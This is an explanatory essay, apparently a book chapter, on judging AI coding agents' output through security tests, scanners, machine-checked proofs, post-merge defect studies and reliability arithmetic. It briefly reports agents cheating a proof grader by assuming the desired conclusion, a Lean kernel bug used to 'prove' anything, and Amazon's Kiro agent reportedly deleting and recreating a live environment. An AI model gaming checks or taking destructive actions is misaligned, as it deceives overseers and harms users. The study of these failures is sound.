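The reminder in the table's last row was a single sentence asking for code that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It almost doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and hardly affected how often the code worked, so there is little reason to leave it out. But even with it, agents almost never prevented a program from revealing data it should withhold or contacting addresses it should refuse. Checking that an index lies within a list is part of writing careful code, but deciding who may see which data requires a policy,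 and the request didn't contain one.

Agents also copy insecure patterns from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The five agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this weakness is not limited to old models.

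When the researchers asked the agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents recognised the flaw about 70% of the time. A separate security review therefore seems worthwhile even if the same model does it, though the 70% comes only from vulnerable code and doesn't show how often the agents would flag safe code by mistake.

In all these studies' security tests, a successful attack proves that the code has a flaw, but a failed attack rules out only that attack, as Sun and colleagues explain. The true share of secure code may therefore be lower than the benchmarks report. Agents can also use successful attacks to repair their code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, a system attacks each patch before accepting it and returns any successful attack to the agent, for up to five rounds of repair. This raised the share of secure patches in every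 reported combination of model and scaffold.

### What a scanner can decide

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find flaws in parts of a program that no test runs. For example, a security scanner can follow a visitor's text from a search box into a database command and report that nothing along the way makes the text safe. Scanners can also find strings that look like passwords and outdated libraries with known flaws, and they apply the same rules to every patch.

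Automatic checks can't decide who should be allowed to see a customer's orders. If a patch shows every order to anyone who logs in, each line of it may be ordinary, and only someone who knows the shop's policy can tell that it's wrong. No scanner can determine, for every possible program, whether a suspicious line could ever cause harm, so every scanner must miss some flaws or raise some false alarms, and most do both. Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to catch than accidental ones because the author can shape the code to get past the checks.

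Wu and colleagues found that many of the existing security tests they collected for their benchmark inspected the source code instead of running it, and that a patch could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of each real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the result still failed.

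*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one "security smell", a pattern that suggests a risk, in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests by agents. A smell is a much weaker finding than a vulnerability that somebody has exploited. The study looked only at sensitive files, such as build settings and scripts, so the rate doesn't apply to agents' pull requests in general.

Two AI models flagged the smells. On 376 changes that people had labelled, about 91% of the models' flags were right, and the models found about 78% of the smells. Of the smells, 82.3% concerned the software supply chain. Typically, a script installed the current version of an outside component instead of naming a fixed version. This is harmless unless somebody tampers with the component, in which case it can do serious harm.

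Scanning for leaked passwords still leaves much to judgement. Sakib and colleagues found that only 74 of 272 apparent passwords and access keys were genuine. People had added about two thirds of the genuine ones, and agents the rest. Human reviewers and automatic tools had flagged only 14 of the 74 before the code went in. A scanner that flagged all 272 would have caught the other 60, but it would also have raised nearly three false alarms for each genuine password or key.

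A warning is far more convincing when someone turns it into a failing test. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They created 1,300 cases by planting faults in six Java projects, then told agents the type and location of each fault. The agents had up to three attempts to write a test that exposed it. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate, at 68.9% of cases, and the weakest combination of agent and model succeeded in 18.2%.

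Faults deep inside a program were harder to expose. Codex exposed one kind of fault 80% of the time when the original test ran at most 40 of the project's functions, but only 52% when that test ran more than 120. An agent that knows which line is faulty still has to work out how to put the program into the exact state in which the fault has a visible effect.

An agent's failure to demonstrate a fault is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a warning. Suppose a scanner raises 100 warnings, half of them real, and an agent demonstrates 34 of the 50 real faults and none of the false ones. The 34 deserve immediate repair. Of the remaining 66 warnings, 16 (about a quarter) are also real. Newer models would probably leave fewer, but a team that closed every undemonstrated warning would still dismiss real faults along with the false alarms.

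## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so it can rule out a fault that affects very few inputs, which random tests can easily miss. This method is called formal verification. It needs a specification, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker, a second program that accepts or rejects the proof.

A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a function can find the largest number in a non-empty list by remembering the first number, reading the others in turn, and switching to a new number whenever that one is larger. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here, it is that the remembered number is one of those read so far and none of them is larger. This is true after the first number. If it is true after *k* numbers, it is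 true after *k* + 1, because the function keeps the larger of the old number and the new one. It is therefore true at the end of a list of any length.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tool. With Dafny, or with Verus for Rust programs, the user adds hints such as loop invariants and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. With Lean, the user builds the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

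### Proofs from strangers

A checker doesn't need to know who wrote a proof, or how. In the 1990s, Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this fact to let an operating system run code from people it had no reason to trust. They called the method proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory outside code may read.
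2. The author supplies the finished code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's system works out from the code which statement needs a proof, then checks that the author has proved that statement.
4. If the proof is valid, the system runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks.

If someone tampers with the code in transit, the check will usually fail. If it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy, as Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checker, which can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code.

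Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Retrying doesn't weaken the evidence, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, however many attempts the agent makes. By contrast, when an agent revises a patch until hidden tests or AI reviewers accept it, their acceptance becomes weaker evidence, because the revisions may have led to a patch with faults that they miss.

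In Necula and Lee's scheme, the recipient wrote the policy. If an agent instead writes the specification as well as the proof, a misreading of the request can affect both.

### Specifying a sort

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. An agent could prove this in a line or two, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

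The specification also has to connect the output with the input. Requiring every input number to appear in the output isn't enough, because the function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. It has to keep the number of copies too:

```
for all positions i < j:   output[i] <= output[j]
for every value v:         count(v, output) = count(v, input)
```

A reviewer who accepts these two lines and trusts the checker can know that the sorting code's results are right without reading the code. This saves a lot of reading if the code is 300 lines of clever optimisation. The reviewer checks the specification instead, where a missing line matters as much as a bug in the code would have.

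Conditions on the input need the same attention. If the specification applies only to lists with at most one item, a function that returns its input unchanged is provably correct.

Even the full version leaves out speed, so the proved function might take hours to sort a million numbers. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) reports five cases in which agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. Their programs gave correct results but could be too slow for some users.

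An agent that misread the request for the shop's till might specify that "the result is the smallest multiple of five cents that is not below the price". It could then prove that its code meets this specification and so turns $1.01 into $1.05. The shop's owner would be much less likely to spot this mistake in a page of Lean than in the agent's plain-language summary.

### "Verified" against what?

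Calling a program verified can mean very little if nobody asks what the specification required. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a set of short programming problems.

Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what the result must be). Dafny had checked other things, such as whether the programs finish, but it had no general requirement to check the answers against. This wasn't an error by the model, since its instructions included an example without a postcondition. Still, the 99.1% figure doesn't show whether the programs give the right answers.

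Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every program to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of the tests may have been faulty, but the most likely explanation for most of the failures is a specification that didn't capture the request. In their example, a function is meant to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least zero, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3 and 7 passes.

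A team can test a specification much as it tests a program, by collecting right and wrong outputs and checking that the specification accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. The value 0 for the list above would expose the weak specification.

Trying to disprove a specification can also expose mistakes. According to figures collected in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of the 189 small Lean verification tasks in the VERINA benchmark and disproved another 23. In those 23 tasks, the statement to be proved was false, so either the program or the specification contained a mistake. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program could meet a given specification, which exposed several errors that the researchers' manual review had missed. Neither method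 will find a requirement that nobody thought of.

### How well models write proofs

In September 2025, the best single model in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) could write a verified program for 76% of 157 specifications in Dafny, but only 31% in Verus. Results have since improved so quickly that several benchmarks are no longer very useful for comparing models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier best | Newest result |
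|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 Dafny programs with missing proof hints | 68% | 89% |
| VERINA | 189 Lean tasks | 5% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 Lean tasks from industrial verification | 3% | 99.5% |
| VeriContest | 1,007 Rust programs from programming contests | 14% | 100% |
| Vero | 43 Lean projects with several modules each | – | 63% |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust code translated into Lean | – | 53% |

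The DafnyBench figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Ganguly and colleagues produced the newest results for VERINA, NTP4VC and AEGIS with a system that runs many copies of Claude Fable 5. For VERINA and NTP4VC, they count a disproof as a success because it also settles the task.

The change is most striking on VeriContest. When the benchmark appeared in May, the best model wrote working code for more than 90% of the problems and a correct specification for roughly half, but an accepted proof for only 14% (*VeriContest*, 2026). By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program correct. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the programs and their specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and the model proved them all in about 35 hours. The proofs cost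 $1,792 in total, with a median of $1.20.

Part of the improvement came from easier conditions. The earlier models had one attempt each, while Opus 5.5 had up to 40 and received Lean's error messages between them. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, with up to ten attempts. Opus 5.5 proved 49, including 18 on its first attempt. Some of those Verus proofs might have been in its training data, but nobody had published Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems.

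The programs are short. One reverses the digits of a whole number, using a single loop and a check that the result isn't too large. Opus 5.5 needed about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean to prove it correct. Older Dafny benchmarks used even smaller tasks, averaging 19 lines according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026).

Vero is closer to ordinary software. Its projects contain an average of 17 functions to write and 63 specifications to prove, and a change to one function can break proofs elsewhere. GPT-5.5, given 90 minutes per project, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The unproved specifications often depended on the same few invariants, which the agent hadn't found. Judging by Opus 5.5's results on VeriContest, newer models would probably complete more projects. The AEGIS result may also understate current ability, because the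 system had only 30 minutes per statement and some of the unproved statements may be false.

In most of these benchmarks, people had already supplied or checked the specification. Success is much rarer when a model has to write the specification, the program and the proof from an English description. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, Vempaty and colleagues' system, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 could now do much better, but writing the proof is no longer the only difficulty.

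### Where verified systems have failed

From February to April 2026, the Lean developer Kim Morrison built a data compression library called lean-zip with Claude Code, in about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

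*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the library with 105 million fuzzing runs, without access to the proofs or any hint that they existed. The agent found two faults but no memory errors in the library's own code, which is impressive because compression software written in C has a long history of such errors.

The first bug was in a part of lean-zip that had no proofs. The code that opens ZIP archives used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with an enormous stated size made the program run out of memory and crash. CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a similar weakness. In 2011, tests using random programs generated by a tool named Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, but none in its verified optimisations.

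The second fault was a false assumption about the environment. Every Lean program depends on supporting code written in C++, called the runtime, which the proofs assume to be correct. When a program requested a very large block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes, so the program could write far past the end of the block. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to that point.

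*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found more examples of both problems. One system, Verdi, relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it arrived. Another, Chapar, relied on the network never losing messages, although it sent them by a method that doesn't guarantee delivery.

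Specifications can also be incomplete. The specification for the third system, IronFleet, didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, so a server that received the same "add 1" message twice and added 2 could have passed verification. A "compressor" that left its data unchanged would satisfy the lean-zip theorem, so the library needs its other proofs about the compression format as well. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker can send anything.

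Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the verified protocols, even though mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs may not be typical of finished products. Testers can still use the study to decide where to look, because the faulty parts were only a few hundred lines each.

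The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug in Lean's kernel that could make it accept a false theorem. The Lean (2026) release notes call the practical risk small, because an attacker able to use the bug already had simpler ways to cheat. A second kernel bug, fixed six days later, was more serious. Lean (2026) warned that a malicious file could use it to "prove" anything, even under the procedure recommended for untrusted proofs. Ramana Kumar had used the bug in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

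Such bugs matter more when the author may be trying to get past the checker. In Vero's tests of writing code and proofs together, the grader rejected the attempt as cheating for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished. One way to cheat is to add the desired conclusion as an assumption. A careful setup therefore freezes the specification, allows only a short list of standard assumptions, and rechecks the finished proof on a clean copy. Running a second checker written by other people also helps, although Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit separate bugs in two checkers.

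### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Proof used to be far too expensive for most software, because the bugs would have cost less. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. By 2009, its proof had taken 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code.

Proofs are still long. On a typical Vero project, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,077 lines of proof for 65 lines of code. But people no longer have to write or read them, and a contest-sized proof costs about a dollar. Kleppmann expects this to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, with people reading specifications and ignoring the code, as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces, but accepts that defining the right specification will then be the hard part.

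The testing company Antithesis is more sceptical. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, it objects that a proved design isn't the code that runs, and that formal specifications are rarely complete. The second objection is much harder to answer, but the first doesn't apply to a proof about the code itself. The Verdi project proved its own implementation of Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in it.

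Some software has a natural specification. Decompression should undo compression, and mathematics defines what many privacy and encryption programs must compute. Amazon, for example, uses a verified program to add the random noise that protects people's data in one of its services. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the proof is more than 12,000 lines long and the program runs over twice as fast as a common alternative. But nobody has a formal definition of a good search page for a shoe shop, and the shop's owner may not know what customers want until they try the page.

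Most patches also change programs that have no formal specification. To prove the Django guard correct, somebody would first need a precise description of the relevant parts of Django and Python, including the rule that `1 == True`. The benchmarks avoid this work by using code that translates easily into Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues, who sell verification, don't yet know how much of their success on VeriContest will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

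A team can still prove one important property without specifying everything else. The original proof-carrying code showed only that a program used memory safely, the property the operating system most depended on. Similarly, the shoe shop could test its search page as usual and prove that the code for reading orders never returns one customer's order to another. The shop would first have to decide whether two people who share an account count as one customer.

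## What does the record after merging show?

Proofs, tests and reviews all depend on people foreseeing the conditions a program will run under. Once a change is released, its use exposes conditions that nobody foresaw. A user may type a name with an apostrophe, or 4,000 users may press "buy" in the same minute. The change also runs alongside programs that its author never looked at, such as a billing system that reads a date the agent has just reformatted.

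Some problems take days or months to appear. A program may leak a little memory with every request and crash after nine days, or its code may slowly become harder to change. Real use is the most realistic test available, but it reveals problems late, and users suffer from the failures.

### Releasing a change in stages

Teams can reduce that price by giving a change to a few users first. A typical staged release works like this:

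1. About 1% of users get the new version, while the rest stay on the old one.
2. Monitoring software compares the two groups' error rates, response times and completed orders.
3. If the new version does no worse, the team raises its share to 10%, then 50%, then everyone.
4. If it does worse, the team rolls back, which means returning everyone to the old version.

Suppose a shop's website takes a million orders a day, and a patch makes one order in 1,000 fail. A full release would cause 1,000 failed orders on the first day, compared with about ten for a 1% release.

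Whether anyone notices those ten extra failures depends on how often orders normally fail. If one in 1,000 normally fails, the shop expects ten failures in the trial group and sees about 20, which would rarely happen by chance. If one in 100 normally fails, the shop expects 100 failures and sees about 110, which is ordinary variation. In that case, the fault would become noticeable only at the next stage, when the shop would see about 1,100 failures instead of 1,000.

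A short trial can also miss code that seldom runs, such as the part that sends monthly invoices. A rollback restores the old code, but it doesn't recover records the new code deleted or recall emails it sent. For a patch that rewrites stored data, a backup that the team has practised restoring is at least as important as the ability to roll back.

### How often does merged code need fixing?

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed pull requests that five coding agents wrote and popular GitHub projects merged. For each one, they looked for a bug fix within 30 days that edited one of the same files. An AI judge, which they had checked against human labels, then decided whether the fix repaired the agent's change.

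Of 4,505 merged pull requests by agents, 22.9% had a possible fix, meaning a later bug fix in the same file, but only 4.5% had a verified one. A team that blamed the agent for every possible fix would therefore overstate the problem about fivefold.

Over a shorter period that allowed a comparison with people, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came in the first week after merging, so that is the best time to watch a change closely.

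The share of the agents' merged changes that were right may be lower than 96%, because a fault counted only if somebody noticed it and repaired it within a month. Audits suggest that about one in ten patches that pass their tests is wrong, and some of the wrong patches that reviewers miss may remain in a project for years before anyone triggers the fault.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, traced individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After adjusting for project and file type, the rate of bug fixing was 51% higher for agents' lines. The difference in how often projects reverted (undid) the code was not statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true rate for agents could be anywhere from 43% lower than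 the rate for people to three and a half times as high.

Projects that merged more code without review also changed lines written by agents more often, relative to lines written by people. Each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with about 6% more such changes. This is consistent with review catching faults, but it is only a correlation. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

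### Is code that lasts good code?

Other researchers measure how long a line survives before anyone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied 215 projects and found no sign that they merge agents' code quickly and soon rewrite it, despite the common suspicion that such code is "disposable". Projects changed agents' lines at a rate 17% lower than people's when every pull request counted equally, but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally.

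The choice between counting lines and counting pull requests matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Rahman and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

| Study | What it measured | Agents | People |
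|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines still unchanged at the end of the study | 75.8% | 65.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed by the end of 2025, with pull requests counted equally | 28.0% | 34.5% |

The third row overstates how well the agents' code survives, because their lines were newer on average and had less time to change. After adjusting for this and for differences between projects, Xia and Miller found no significant difference in survival.

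The survival of a line of code is weak evidence of its quality. A line may last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it. It may also be changed for a good reason, such as adding a new feature. Bug fixes are more informative, if researchers can identify them. One keyword search for security work counted every commit containing "auth", so it also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

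In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost never appeared shorter-lived than code written by people. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that its code changed sooner than people's, but only three did once the analysis accounted for lines in the same project being related. One commit can change hundreds of lines at once, so those lines are not independent evidence.

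Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five published studies to their own data and found that a single choice could change each result. Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes depends on which commits are counted as fixes. Still, two studies with different methods both found that agents' code needed roughly one and a half times as many fixes, which is a reasonable working figure for agents of 2025 and early 2026. Current agents may do better. This kind of evidence always describes older models because researchers have to wait for faults to appear.

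### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Even if every change works, a hundred of them can leave a program harder to maintain. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project.

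The researchers compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that showed no sign of using Cursor. They used a statistical model to choose the comparison projects by programming language, age and recent activity, matching fast-growing projects with other fast-growing ones. They then used difference-in-differences, the method from the Harvard study of review delays, to estimate what would have happened without Cursor.

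The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. By the third month, neither gain was detectable. The harm to code quality lasted longer. Averaged over the months after adoption, an automatic code analyser gave 30.3% more warnings than expected, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, was 41.6% higher.

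Much of this increase came from having more code. In a second analysis that held the amount of code constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

Complexity alone does not seem to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. More complex projects slowed down afterwards, but He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the benefit of Cursor completely. They think many developers probably tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

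A settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so a company with strict review could see different results. However, complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the rise.

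### Delivery figures from companies

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software teams about how fast and how reliably they release code. Its change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases to users) that fail. Its rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025).

According to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, DORA found that teams using more AI released software faster but had more failed changes and more rework. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gain in speed was "not a huge improvement". DORA reports the effects relative to the variation among teams, so the results suggest whether speed, failures and rework rise or fall with AI use, but not how likely a particular change is to fail.

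Vendors publish more dramatic numbers. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request and a 54% rise in bugs per developer for 2026. These figures come from data that Faros AI collects through the tools it sells for measuring engineering teams, not from DORA. They also depend on what each customer records as an incident.

A rise of 242.7% means about 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. By contrast, the company that tripled its pull requests in ten months saw no rise in the share of changes it reversed. Both results could be true because incidents and reversals are different, but a team would be wise to measure its own rate before relying on either.

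### Two disputes at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours, according to The Decoder.

Amazon called this user error and blamed misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also said any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

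The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could have chosen a destructive step and the permissions could have allowed it. Amazon's response addressed people's part in the process. Its new safeguards included mandatory peer review and staff training, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026).

The other dispute concerns an outage at Amazon's online store in early March 2026. Some customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to a tracking site. Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune adds that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting the briefing was written for.

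Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

If Amazon is right, the agent wrote no code, so no study of agents' patches would include that incident, and checking patches more carefully wouldn't have prevented it. Narrow permissions and staged releases limit the damage whether the mistake comes from an agent, an engineer or an outdated wiki page.

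### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent's changes have caused no failures so far. If each change independently has a chance *p* of causing one, the chance that *n* changes in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this 95% upper bound, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

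| Changes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 50 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 4 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | about 1,150 years |

The bound is not the most likely rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula that, with no other information, puts the chance that the next change succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 successes, the chance that the next change fails is about 0.1%. That is low enough for most websites, where a failure means a quick rollback.

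The record also has to include every failure. If the team notices only half of them, the bound on the failure rate after 1,000 apparently clean changes doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. A single known failure among the 1,000 raises the 0.3% bound to about 0.47%.

The same difficulty affects a program that has run for a long time without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that, again with no other information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be equally confident that it would last a billion hours, one would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

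Some systems do need failure rates this low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. One copy that just met this standard would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

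Fixing faults as they turn up improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing the testing about 12-fold made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

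If a million people use a program around the clock, it accumulates five thousand years of running in less than two days. Evidence about popular software therefore builds up quickly, and users soon encounter its rare faults. But every repair or new feature may introduce another fault, and when agents change a program 50 times a week, no version runs for long.

### When an old record stops applying

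Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons why success with earlier products may not carry over to a new one. The earlier sample may have been lucky, or the new product may differ in some way that matters. The 3/*n* rule allows only for luck.

One obvious difference is a new model, which may be better on average and still fail on a kind of change that the old model handled well. New instructions or tools can have a similar effect, and so can wider permissions, as the Kiro incident suggests. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two software products or projects are, so there is no formula for how much of an old record to keep.

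An agent's record is weaker evidence when its tasks get harder, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose that 950 of an agent's 1,000 clean changes corrected text on web pages and 50 changed a database. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for all the changes together, but 3/50, or 6%, for the database changes. A team that sees only the total may decide to give the agent more database work, even though the record contains little evidence about that work.

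Models also change faster than teams can build long records of their work. Cognition replaced its SWE-2 model with SWE-2.1 after four weeks. A team merging 50 changes a week would have merged 200 from the old model in that time, enough to show a failure rate below 1.5% if none failed. Before switching, the team could give the new model some past requests and compare the results with the code the team merged. This would expose some new weaknesses, but the new model would still have no record in production.

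## How much evidence is enough for a particular change?

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the patches that pass their tests are defective, and a team adds a check that catches 75% of defective patches but wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. Out of 1,000 patches that pass their tests, the check accepts 75 of the 300 defective ones and 560 of the 700 good ones, so 11.8% of the accepted patches are still defective.

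A second, independent check of the same quality accepts about 19 of those 75 defective patches and 448 of the 560 good ones, which lowers the defective share to 4.0%. But if the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts all 635 patches, the defective share stays at 11.8%, and the team learns nothing from the second approval.

Most pairs of checks fall in between, because reviewers make some of the same mistakes. The useful figure is how many of the 75 remaining defective patches the second check catches. If it catches half of them and still rejects 20% of the good patches, 7.7% of the accepted patches are defective.

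The result also depends heavily on the starting defect rate. Passing an independent check with catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f* multiplies the odds that a patch is defective by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), which here is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31.

| Defective before the checks | After one check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
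| 60% | 31.9% | 12.8% |

A team that starts with 10% bad patches and uses one check ends up slightly better off than a team that starts with 30% and uses two. It also rejects fewer good patches, 20% instead of 36%.

Better instructions can lower the share of patches that are unacceptable before any check. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, gave a coding agent 40 tasks in one company's software. The agent did each task once with only the request, and once also with a list of which files it could edit, had to edit, should only read or had to leave alone. With the list, the number of fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18, and unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22. This was a small pilot in a single repository, but if the gain held, the check in the example would leave 28% of accepted patches unacceptable instead of 52%.

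### What would a failure cost?

Whether 4.0% is low enough depends on what happens when a defective patch gets through. Suppose a second, independent check takes $100 of an engineer's time, and each good patch it wrongly rejects causes $200 of extra work. Running it on a patch that has passed the first check then costs about $135 on average. It stops a defective patch about 8.9% of the time, so it pays for itself if a failure would cost more than about $1,500.

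A third check would be worth its cost only if a failure would cost more than about $4,600, because fewer defective patches remain for it to catch. A spelling mistake on a help page doesn't justify a second or third check. If a failure would cost $50,000, the same arithmetic supports four more checks after the first, but few teams could find that many checks that don't make the same mistakes.

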